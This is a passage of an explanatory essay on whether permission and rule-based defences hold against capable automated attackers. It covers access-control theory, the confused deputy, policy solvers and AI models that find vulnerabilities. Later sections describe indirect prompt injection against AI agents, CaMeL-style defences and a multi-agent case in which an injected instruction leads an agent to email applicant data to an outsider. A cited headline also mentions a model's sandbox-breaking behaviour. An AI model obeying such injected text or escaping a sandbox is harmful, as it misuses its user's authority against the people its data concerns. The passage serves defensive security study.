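# Can rule-based and permission-based software defences withstand capable automated attackers?

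## What the claim says and what a rule-based defence is

A rule-based defence uses conditions written in software to decide whether a computer carries out a request. Much of everyday computer security works this way, including file permissions, the sandbox that limits what a web page can reach on a laptop, and the cloud policy that lists which program may open which database. Security engineers have known since at least the early 1970s that such defences fail in cases their designers overlooked. AI systems that search for those cases have strengthened the old claim that an attacker who searches well enough will defeat any defence made only of rules. People interpret that claim in quite different ways, some much easier to support than others.

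### One check on a file server

When an employee named Mara asks to read the salary file on a company's file server, the server checks a table for an entry that allows her to read it. The server's code contains a rule that it sends the file if there is such an entry and otherwise refuses. The entry is a permission, which is a recorded right of a user or program to perform a given operation on a given object.

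Now suppose the programmer wrote the server to check the file name exactly as the user typed it, and to expand any abbreviations only after the check. The server can then check one file and send another. This flaw is a vulnerability because it lets someone violate the policy the company intended. A request written to take advantage of it is an exploit. The flaw exists even though every permission in the table is one the company meant to give and the code does exactly what the programmer wrote.

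Whether the server is secure depends on the threat model, which is the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see, do and spend. The permission check gives some protection against a stranger who can only send requests over the network, but none against a burglar who takes the disk. Security also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For the salary file, that includes the check, the login program that decided the request came from Mara, the operating system, any code that edits the permission table, and the processor. Lampson points out in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* that a trusted system must be trusted for something in particular, so the components that must work to keep salaries secret differ slightly from those that must work to keep the server running.

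### The reference monitor

The US Air Force met this problem early. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs on it, so the attacker might be a legitimate user who was already inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. This is a component that checks every access by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the policy authorises. Anderson gave it three requirements:

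- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor might, but this check was not always invoked. A program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson thought it enough to mention that several break-in exercises had succeeded. He added that every other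 commercial system of the time was open to similar criticism.

Anderson stated the limits of the concept. A reference monitor depends on the assumptions that the system has identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the building, that nobody can interfere with the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

He also explained why hiring people to attack a system cannot replace analysis. A team that breaks in shows that a flaw exists, but if it fails, the owner knows only that this team failed, and in Anderson's words the security state of the system is "unknown". As of 1972, no team was known to have failed. The same limit applies to an AI system that searches a program for flaws and finds none.

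### Design principles, and the one that has no number

Three years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They added two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. Five of the ten matter for the claim about rules.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, much as Anderson required. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts such as reusing the result of an earlier check. If a server stores yesterday's approval for Mara to read a file, it will keep sending her the file after the company withdraws her permission, unless something also updates the stored approval.

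Fail-safe defaults means that the server refuses a request unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains. If the server used a list of prohibitions instead, an error would tend to let somebody in, and normal use might never reveal it.

Least privilege gives each program and user only the rights the job needs, which limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to audit. Economy of mechanism keeps the design small and simple. People rarely try forbidden paths in their ordinary work, so normal use doesn't reveal the bugs there. Finding them requires reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there isn't much of it.

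The work factor is one of the two imperfect principles. Under it, the designer compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Sometimes that effort is easy to calculate. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ four-letter passwords, which would take a long time to type at a terminal but less than half a second for a computer that tries a million a second. For many protection mechanisms, however, there is no such figure. A systematic attack, such as trying every key in turn, may be logically impossible, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder judged it very difficult to estimate how long such a search would take.

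Most of the present dispute is about that last difficulty. If attackers become a thousand times faster at guessing passwords, the defender can work out how many letters to add. But the defender can't tell how much protection is left when attackers become a thousand times better at finding implementation errors, because the defender never knew how much work it took to find them before.

### The automated attacker in 2026

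An automated attacker is a program that finds and uses vulnerabilities with little or no human help. In 2026 it is usually an AI agent, meaning a language model that can read code, run programs, look at the results and choose what to try next. A well-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic put a copy of the target program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, then asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model could look for possible flaws in the code and test them on the running program. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each focused on a different file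 so that they would not all report the same flaw. A final run of the model reviewed each report to judge whether the flaw was real and important, and human specialists checked the most severe ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

In these tests, the model had the source code, could fail any number of times, and had no defender watching it. The tests are therefore good evidence on whether flaws exist and whether a machine can find them, but weaker evidence on whether it could get into a monitored live network. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are also memory-handling errors, which a testing tool can confirm almost perfectly. The flaw in Mara's file server is a logic bug, a gap between what the code does and what the security policy requires. Reports of logic bugs are harder to confirm because the program never does anything that a tool would recognise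 as illegal, though Carlini and colleagues say the model finds these bugs reliably too.

Results from April 2026 are better read as a lower bound on what attackers can do than as a current measurement, because newer models soon followed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use, in June, less than three months after it had judged existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September generation as one model with two levels of safeguards, with Mythos reserved for users in its trusted access programmes. Version 5.2 followed in November. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says its discovery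 metrics on Firefox were roughly twice those of 5.1, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers the same month and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for its predecessor.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues drew on their tests to distinguish friction from hard barriers, and the distinction is useful well beyond those tests. Friction makes an attack tedious but not impossible, and a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps fast. A hard barrier makes an attack impossible, or infeasible with realistic resources, while its assumptions hold. Burying the salary file under a dozen oddly named folders is friction. Encrypting it with a sound cipher and keeping the key on a different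 machine is a hard barrier against someone who steals the disk.

The line is harder to draw than these two cases suggest. Carlini and colleagues count address randomisation among the hard barriers. This technique loads the operating system at an unpredictable place in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. Yet the same report describes how Mythos Preview got past it on Linux by using another vulnerability that revealed the addresses. The two statements are compatible only because of the condition in the definition. Address randomisation depends on the assumption that the addresses are secret, and it failed once the attacker knew them. Whether a defence is hard therefore depends on its assumptions, which need as much scrutiny as the defence itself.

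### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that rules will fall to enough search comes in at least three strengths:

- (a) Large unverified systems will yield to enough search.
- (b) Verified and layered systems will yield too. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Layering, or defence in depth, arranges several protections so that one failure does not give the attacker the goal.
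- (c) No system of rules can hold against a sufficiently capable attacker.

Let $B$ be the set of inputs, or sequences of inputs, that make a system violate its intended policy. Version (a) is that in large unverified systems $B$ has members and good attackers will find one. Version (b) adds that $B$ has members even where someone has proved a model of the system correct, because the real system differs from the model, and that an attacker can find a way through all the layers together. Version (c) is that $B$ is never empty for any system anybody could build. Many successful break-ins support (a), and a break-in at a verified system is evidence for (b). Version (c) needs an argument instead, because no number of break-ins establishes it, since the next system might be the exception, and for Anderson's reason no number of failed attacks refutes it.

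Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional, contains the best short case for (a). A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has around $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, and it receives a billion inputs a second chosen without regard to the flaw, the first bad one takes about $10^{2300}$ tries, or $10^{2291}$ seconds. The universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old, so testing on random inputs would never reveal the problem. An attacker who understands the program chooses inputs deliberately and may find a bad one anyway. Yudkowsky locates the danger in this selection, which steers the program into weird states that it would practically never enter by accident.

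Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for mathematically proven safeguards around AI, puts (a) more bluntly. He thinks a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit any holes in it. But he cannot accept (c), because his programme depends on proofs a powerful AI could not get round.

The security writer Bruce Schneier seems closest to (c). *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) argued that AI systems would find loopholes in tax codes and financial regulation as well as in software. He expected the most exposed systems to be those that are well specified and almost entirely digital, because a machine can only optimise against rules, goals and feedback that someone has formalised. Ambiguity protects other systems for a while. In May 2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* applied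 the argument to existing models and noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. In both essays he expects defenders to gain in the long run, because the same search can find flaws before the software ships. That forecast is hard to reconcile with an inexhaustible supply of usable loopholes. The 2021 essay does say that any goal people specify "will necessarily be incomplete", but it is discussing goals in human language, such as King Midas's wish, and the point does not obviously apply to a table with a user, an operation and a file in each row.

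The intuitive objection to (c) is that a correct rule has no loophole to find. If Mara's server is reduced to the check itself, with 50 users, 1,000 files and two operations, there are 100,000 possible requests, few enough to compare the server's answer to each with what the company wants. If they all match, $B$ is empty for that check and cleverness doesn't help the attacker. Yudkowsky grants in the same dialogue that the enemy's intelligence does not matter against a system with no ways to misbehave at all.

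The intuition is logically sound and poses a real problem for (c), but it covers less than it appears to. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove met because someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole. The 100,000 comparisons don't cover the login program, the disk, or what happens after the server grants access. If an attacker tricks Mara, or a program running under her name, into requesting the salary file, the server will correctly approve the request.

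## How permission systems decide, and how permitted requests cause harm

When Mara asks for the salary file, the server checks her request against the current permissions in its table. But the table changes as people create and share files and join or leave teams. A company that wants to know whether an outsider could ever read the file has to consider every table the current one could become. Even if no outsider can ever get the permission, a program that holds it for a good reason may use it on an outsider's behalf.

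### The access matrix

The standard model of a permission system is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, since one program can have rights over another. In a matrix $P$, the cell $P[s,o]$ holds the rights that subject $s$ has over object $o$. A row lists everything one subject may do, and a column lists every subject with rights over one object.

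*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines precisely how the matrix changes. It changes only through commands, each with a list of conditions followed by a list of operations. A condition tests whether a particular right is present in a particular cell. If all the conditions hold, the system carries out the operations in order. The six operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, the command for making a new file creates an object and enters the right *own* into the creator's cell for that file. Another command lets anyone with *own* over a file enter *read* into someone else's cell for it.

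Commands contain no loops or branches, and they cannot test whether a right is absent. Harrison and colleagues deliberately limited the model in this way so they could study protection without bringing in general computation. The model can still describe real systems, though this sometimes takes a workaround. Unix at the time let an owner make a file readable by everyone, but no single command in the model can add that right to an unlimited number of cells. Harrison and colleagues therefore treated each file as a subject and stored an "anyone can read" mark in the file's cell for itself, which the command for reading checks.

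### Two harmless rules that leak a right

Suppose a company has three users, Mara, Omar and Lena. Mara owns the salary file and can read it, while the other two have no rights over it. The company wants Mara to decide who reads the file, and its administrator adds two commands:

- APPOINT$(x, y, f)$: if $x$ has *own* over file $f$, enter *review* into $y$'s cell for $f$.
- CONSULT$(x, y, f)$: if $x$ has *review* over file $f$, enter *read* into $y$'s cell for $f$.

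APPOINT is for naming somebody to organise a review, and CONSULT is for showing the file to a specialist. If the system had only APPOINT, nobody new could ever read the file, because APPOINT never enters *read*. If it had only CONSULT, nobody new could read it either, because nobody holds *review* and there would be no way to get it. With both commands, two steps are enough:

| User | Rights over the file at the start | After Mara appoints Omar | After Omar consults Lena |
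|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | own, read | own, read | own, read |
| Omar | none | review | review |
| Lena | none | none | read |

Lena can now read the salaries, although Mara never decided that she should. Omar could also have read them himself. Both commands worked as the administrator wrote them, and a reviewer who saw either command alone would have been right to approve it.

Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right when it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. Such a leak may be welcome, since permissions exist partly to let people share files. They thought users should at least be able to find out, before giving a right away, whether it could then be passed on to someone unauthorised. Mara would want to know this before she appoints Omar.

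The question makes sense only if we set aside people who could leak the right but can be trusted not to. Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting them from the matrix. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, point out that this is a mistake, because other people's commands can still pass a right through a trusted user's cells. Li and Tripunitara instead keep trusted users in the matrix and exclude only the changes those users would start themselves.

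### Why no general test for leaks exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the question of whether a right can ever leak is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every set of commands, starting matrix and right.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of instructions. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a given final state $q_f$. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any Turing machine:

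1. Each tape cell the machine has visited becomes a subject, giving $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k$. Each $s_i$ has *own* over $s_{i+1}$, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If cell $i$ contains the symbol $X$, then $s_i$ has a right named $X$ over itself.
3. If the machine is in state $q$ and is looking at cell $j$, then $s_j$ has a right named $q$ over itself.
4. The last subject has a right named *end* over itself.
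5. Each instruction becomes a command, or two commands if the machine moves right.

The instruction "in state $q$, reading $X$, write $Y$, move left and enter state $p$" becomes a command on two neighbouring subjects, $s$ and $s'$. The command runs only if *own* is in $P[s,s']$ and both $q$ and $X$ are in $P[s',s']$. It then deletes $q$ and $X$ from $P[s',s']$, enters $Y$ there and enters $p$ into $P[s,s]$. For a move to the right, one command handles the ordinary case and another handles the end of the visited tape, where it creates a new subject that holds the blank symbol.

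At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the Turing machine step by step. The right $q_f$ leaks exactly when the machine enters state $q_f$. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine enters a given state, which is impossible.

Writing a separate test for each permission system doesn't solve this. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine given to it as input. If the matrix imitates a universal machine, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix, even though the set of commands is fixed. Real computers have limited memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but answering it may not be practical. Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands that create things, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.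 Problems this hard probably take exponential time.

The theorem rules out a method for deciding safety that works for all systems. It leaves open whether a particular system is safe, so it doesn't show that every system of rules will fail against a sufficiently capable attacker. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is unambiguous.

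Tripunitara and Li give an example in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants *read* requires the person granting it to hold *read* already. Nobody holds *read* at the start, so nobody can ever get it. A system's designer can choose commands that make this kind of argument possible.

The theorem implies an advantage for the attacker. If a right can leak, some finite sequence of commands leaks it, and anyone can confirm this by replaying the sequence. An attacker who tries every sequence in order of length will eventually find it, though the search may take too long to be useful. If the right can't leak, the search may never end, and as with Anderson's break-in teams, failing to find a leak doesn't prove that the system is safe. To know that it is safe, the owner needs a proof, and must therefore have built a system for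 which someone can find one.

### Systems where the question has an answer

One way to make leaks decidable is to allow each command only one operation. Harrison and colleagues call these systems mono-operational. A command in such a system can't both create a subject and give it rights, so creating lots of new subjects doesn't help an attacker. This puts a limit on how long the shortest leak can be. If $R$ is the set of rights and $S$ and $O$ are the subjects and objects at the start, then in a system without commands for creating things the shortest leak takes at most

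$$|R|\,(|S|+1)\,(|O|+1)+1$$

steps. Mara's company has three rights, three subjects and four objects (the users count as objects too), so the bound is $3 \times 4 \times 5 + 1 = 61$. Her two commands have one operation each, and the leak took only two steps.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original proof. It assumed that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak, but under the paper's own definition, losing a right and getting it back counts as a leak. Their corrected bounds for systems that can create things are somewhat larger but still polynomial, so the result stands. However, the result is not much use in practice, and Harrison and colleagues themselves cautioned against celebrating it. Even the simple Unix example falls outside the class it covers, because making a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

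Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the narrow boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. In a system that never deletes or destroys anything, it is decidable whether a leak is possible if each command tests for only one right, but undecidable if commands may test for two.

The take-grant model fixes the commands in advance instead. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* credits it to Jones, Lipton and Snyder, who published it in the same year as the undecidability theorem. The model represents a system as a graph in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ is labelled with the rights that $x$ has over $y$. If $x$ has the *take* right over $y$, then $x$ can copy any right that $y$ holds. If $x$ has the *grant* right over $y$, then $x$ can give $y$ any right that $x$ holds. The only other rules let subjects create new subjects or objects and remove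 their own rights.

Bishop explains how to test whether a right can spread. Two subjects joined by a *take* or *grant* arrow, in either direction, can pass any right between them if they cooperate. A group of subjects linked in this way is an island, and any right that one member has can reach all the others. Islands can also exchange rights along bridges, which are certain paths through passive objects. Roughly, a user can acquire a right if a chain of islands and bridges connects that user to someone who already has it. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though users may create any number of new objects. However, designers can express only the policies that these few rules allow.

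Checking for possible leaks is also manageable in ordinary file sharing, where owners decide who gets access. Li and Tripunitara describe the belief that leaks are undecidable in such systems as a myth. Their algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early and influential version, has a running time that grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input makes the analysis take about eight times as long.

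Bishop calls a model safe if it cannot reach a state with an unwanted transfer of rights, and a system secure only if the model is safe and the software implements it correctly. He also shows that information can spread without any transfer of rights. If Mara reads the salary file and writes a summary in a folder that Lena can open, the matrix does not change. The take-grant model has a second set of rules for tracking such flows, but a test that checks only for new permissions does not detect them.

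### The confused deputy

A program can cause this kind of trouble without anyone on the inside meaning to. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
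3. A user running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
4. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it as the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

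The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission correctly. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the operators and the user. It was supposed to use the operators' authority for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

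The obvious repairs all had problems. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, or even just to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. Protecting only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The developers eventually let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

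Hardy noticed that the code for writing debugging output had been correct when somebody wrote it. It became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. To find the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file. A rule-based defence can come to miss cases in this way even when nobody makes a mistake in the code they are working on.

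Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability combines the name of an object with the right to use it, and a program can't forge one. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user who can't write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. The compiler would no longer handle file names, so nobody could give it a misleading one.

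UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to do the same thing in ordinary Unix. A separate launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. Unix refers to open files by number, but a program can't gain access to a new file by guessing numbers.

Hardy reports that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists, because one mechanism replaced several. He warns that adding capabilities on top of the old mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Later designers used capabilities throughout the seL4 operating-system kernel and built them into processors.

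Capabilities remove the confusion about whose authority a program is using, but they don't check whether using that authority is a good idea. If a user who is allowed to write to BILL supplies a capability for the file by mistake, the compiler will still overwrite it.

### Asking a solver about a policy

Few people can read a rule with fourteen "ands" and "ors" and be sure what it permits, and a large cloud customer's policies are much longer. Amazon therefore analyses its cloud's access policies with an automated reasoning tool, Zelkova, which translates them into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. According to *Cedar* (2024), developers write their access rules as separate policies rather than scattering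 them through an application's code, and Cedar's engine decides each request.

Suppose an administrator rewrites a policy to make it tidier and wants to be sure that it doesn't allow anything new. Let $A_{\text{old}}(r)$ mean that the old policy allows request $r$, and $A_{\text{new}}(r)$ that the new one does. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

$$A_{\text{new}}(r) \wedge \neg A_{\text{old}}(r).$$

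An analysis tool can search for a request that the new policy allows but the old one refused. If it finds one, the administrator has a concrete example of what went wrong. If it proves that none exists, the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Swapping the two policies and repeating the search shows whether the new policy refuses anything the old one allowed. The administrator can also compare the new policy with a statement of intent instead of the old policy, such as "only members of the payroll group may read salary files".

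A proof of this kind covers every possible request, including requests with file names nobody has thought of yet, so it establishes far more than comparing 100,000 requests one by one. The undecidability theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the solver checks what a policy allows now, not what a series of future changes might lead to. The result depends on translating the policy correctly. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a sound and complete translation, so the solver neither overlooks a forbidden request nor reports one that couldn't happen.

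The engine that applies the policies must also work correctly, since it belongs to the trusted computing base of every application that uses it. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers modelled the engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved important properties of the model. They found and fixed four bugs while modelling the component that checks policies for mistakes and proving it sound. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, so confidence in it still rests partly on tests of whether it behaves like the model.

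Even if an engine is proved to enforce its policy correctly, the policy itself can be wrong. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that a machine can check a general aim such as confidentiality only after people turn it into a specific condition, and that an attacker may defeat the aim without violating the condition. One of his examples, in which nobody had written down the aim, is the image editor Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. When a user cropped a picture, the editor marked part of it as removed but left the data in the file. Anyone who cropped a credit card out of a photograph and shared the result therefore shared the card too. The recipients were allowed to read the file, so no permission check could have helped.

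The same thing could happen at Mara's company. A solver might prove that only the payroll group can read the salary file, while a nightly backup copies the file somewhere else. At Tymshare, a solver could have proved that the user who destroyed the billing records had no permission to write to them.

### Checks that never happen

A policy engine can't block a request that never reaches it. In their April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues say the model found many flaws of this general kind in web applications. Some let a person who had not logged in become an administrator. Others let an attacker log in to an account without the password or the two-factor code. In the access matrix, the first group let attackers add rights to their own row, and the second let them act from another user's row. Both kinds of attack could work even if every entry in the matrix had been correct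 beforehand.

These findings are Anthropic's own claims. The software's maintainers had not yet fixed any of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so Carlini and colleagues did not name the products or explain what went wrong. This makes it hard to know how important the affected software was, or whether the flaws came from missing checks, badly written checks or something else.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's success to its ability to tell what a piece of code is for and compare that with what the code does. For example, it can recognise that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if the code has a path that admits everyone. A solver needs somebody to write down the intended policy. If a model can infer the policy from the surrounding code, it can look for missed cases in the large amount of software that has no written policy.

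The report also mentions a Linux flaw that involves no forbidden access. The operating system deliberately gave ordinary programs a memory address, which was enough for an attacker to defeat address randomisation.

### AI agents as deputies

An AI agent that handles someone's email, calendar and files resembles Tymshare's compiler because it acts with its user's authority while processing material from other people. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, makes this comparison and recommends capabilities as the remedy. The agent's position is worse in one respect, because a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the name of the debugging file separately from its own instructions.

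Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read while working for someone else. If the agent follows these instructions, it sends a message or opens a file using its user's permissions, and the access check correctly approves the action.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a rule-based defence called CaMeL in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Suppose Mara asks her agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to her colleague Julie:

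1. One language model, the privileged model, sees Mara's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the database. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the records and writes the summary. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the data against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

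An instruction hidden in the database may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to a program the privileged model has already written. It can at most influence which existing branches the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The labels the software attaches to data are also called capabilities, although they differ a little from Hardy's. They record information such as who may read a value, and the policy uses them to decide where the value may go.

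Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and sending messages, in which some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was considerably more secure than defences that restrict the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, and that it lost comparatively little usefulness. They also built a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

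CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only adjust the prompt or filter the input, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the model has to write a whole program instead of just choosing a tool. Scores for usefulness under attack need careful interpretation because AgentDojo itself has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the agent must pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's details, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence.

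Learned filters, which try to recognise malicious text, tend to do much worse once attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one filter stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% through after an automated attacker revised the attacks' wording. It also found that some defences that restrict the agent's actions still gave real protection against adaptive attacks. This is a point in favour of rules, because a filter has to recognise each new phrasing of an attack, whereas a rule about which tools the agent may use works the same way however persuasive the text is.

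CaMeL's guarantee nevertheless disappears when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents: one coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The first two treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, so it had no effect on them. But the coordinating agent included the database summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Although each agent followed its rules, the messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the intended colleague.

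The 0.2% success rate therefore makes the arrangement look safer than it is. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, control-flow integrity always fails in a system with more than one such agent if any tool returns untrusted data. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. It reduced successful attacks to 0.0% in the same tests but made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models.

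An attacker can also corrupt the data an agent uses without changing its plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the markers separating one piece of data from another, so that the quarantined model picks out the wrong value. The agent might then carry out the steps its user wanted, but with a value the attacker chose. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents, 25.0% against CaMeL without security policies, and 23.1% against CaMeL with them. A strict version, which also tracked untrusted data that affected the program's choices indirectly, stopped all the attacks in the test. But Böhme's difficulty remains, because the software can enforce only the conditions somebody thought to write. The policies have to cover every harmful flow of data, and according to the paper, writing complete ones is much harder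 in real settings.

The hardest cases for rules are requests in which the user doesn't say what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and let the content the agent read determine it. If Mara tells her agent to do whatever an email asks, the plan has to come from the email, so CaMeL can't carry out her request and still prevent the email from influencing the plan.

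## How a missed case becomes control of the system

In the examples so far, an attacker who found a missed case gained one thing from it, such as a file, a new permission or a misdirected email. Some flaws give an attacker far more, because the program keeps running and accepting input after the mistake, with its memory in a state the programmer never considered. The attacker can sometimes use that state to control what the program does next.

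### The machine the programmer had in mind

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, which he treats as a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Any real program fits this description because computers have limited memory, though the set of states may be enormous and hardly anyone writes it down.

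The programmer works with a general-purpose computer, whose state is everything in its memory plus its place in the program. The code makes this computer imitate the machine the programmer intended, and a software flaw is a place where the imitation fails. Dullien points out that nobody can define a flaw without some idea of what the program was meant to do.

His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If a user sends a pair whose password is already stored, the server outputs the matching stored secret and deletes the stored pair. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. The security requirement is that an attacker who sends $n$ inputs has at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of getting somebody else's secret, which is no better than guessing.

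Dullien sorts the computer's possible states into three groups:

- Sane states represent a state of the intended machine.
- Transitory states occur on the way from one sane state to the next, for instance when the server has written a password but not yet its secret. They always lead to the intended state, whatever the attacker sends.
- Weird states are all the rest. They mean nothing in terms of the design.

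A programming error or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. Nobody expected this state, so the program has no special instructions for it and keeps applying its ordinary ones. Each input now has an effect that nobody designed, and the attacker chooses which inputs to send and in what order. In effect, the attacker is writing a program with inputs as its instructions. Dullien calls the resulting computer a weird machine. The term is older than his paper, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* links it to talks that described advanced exploitation as finding such a machine inside the target and programming it.

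Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, using the flaw to enter a weird state, and then programming the weird machine until it violates a security requirement. The attacker has to study the target to work out what each of the weird machine's instructions does, which is often laborious. Defenders can rarely tell how much such a machine can do.

### One flipped bit in two versions of a program

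Dullien wrote two versions of the password server and gave the attacker an unrealistically strong power. The attacker can stop the program at any moment and flip one bit anywhere in memory, except in seven cells that represent the processor's registers.

One version keeps its records in a linked list. Each record has three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next record. This version falls to a single flip:

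1. The attacker stores some records of their own next to the victim's, then changes an address so that it points one cell too far.
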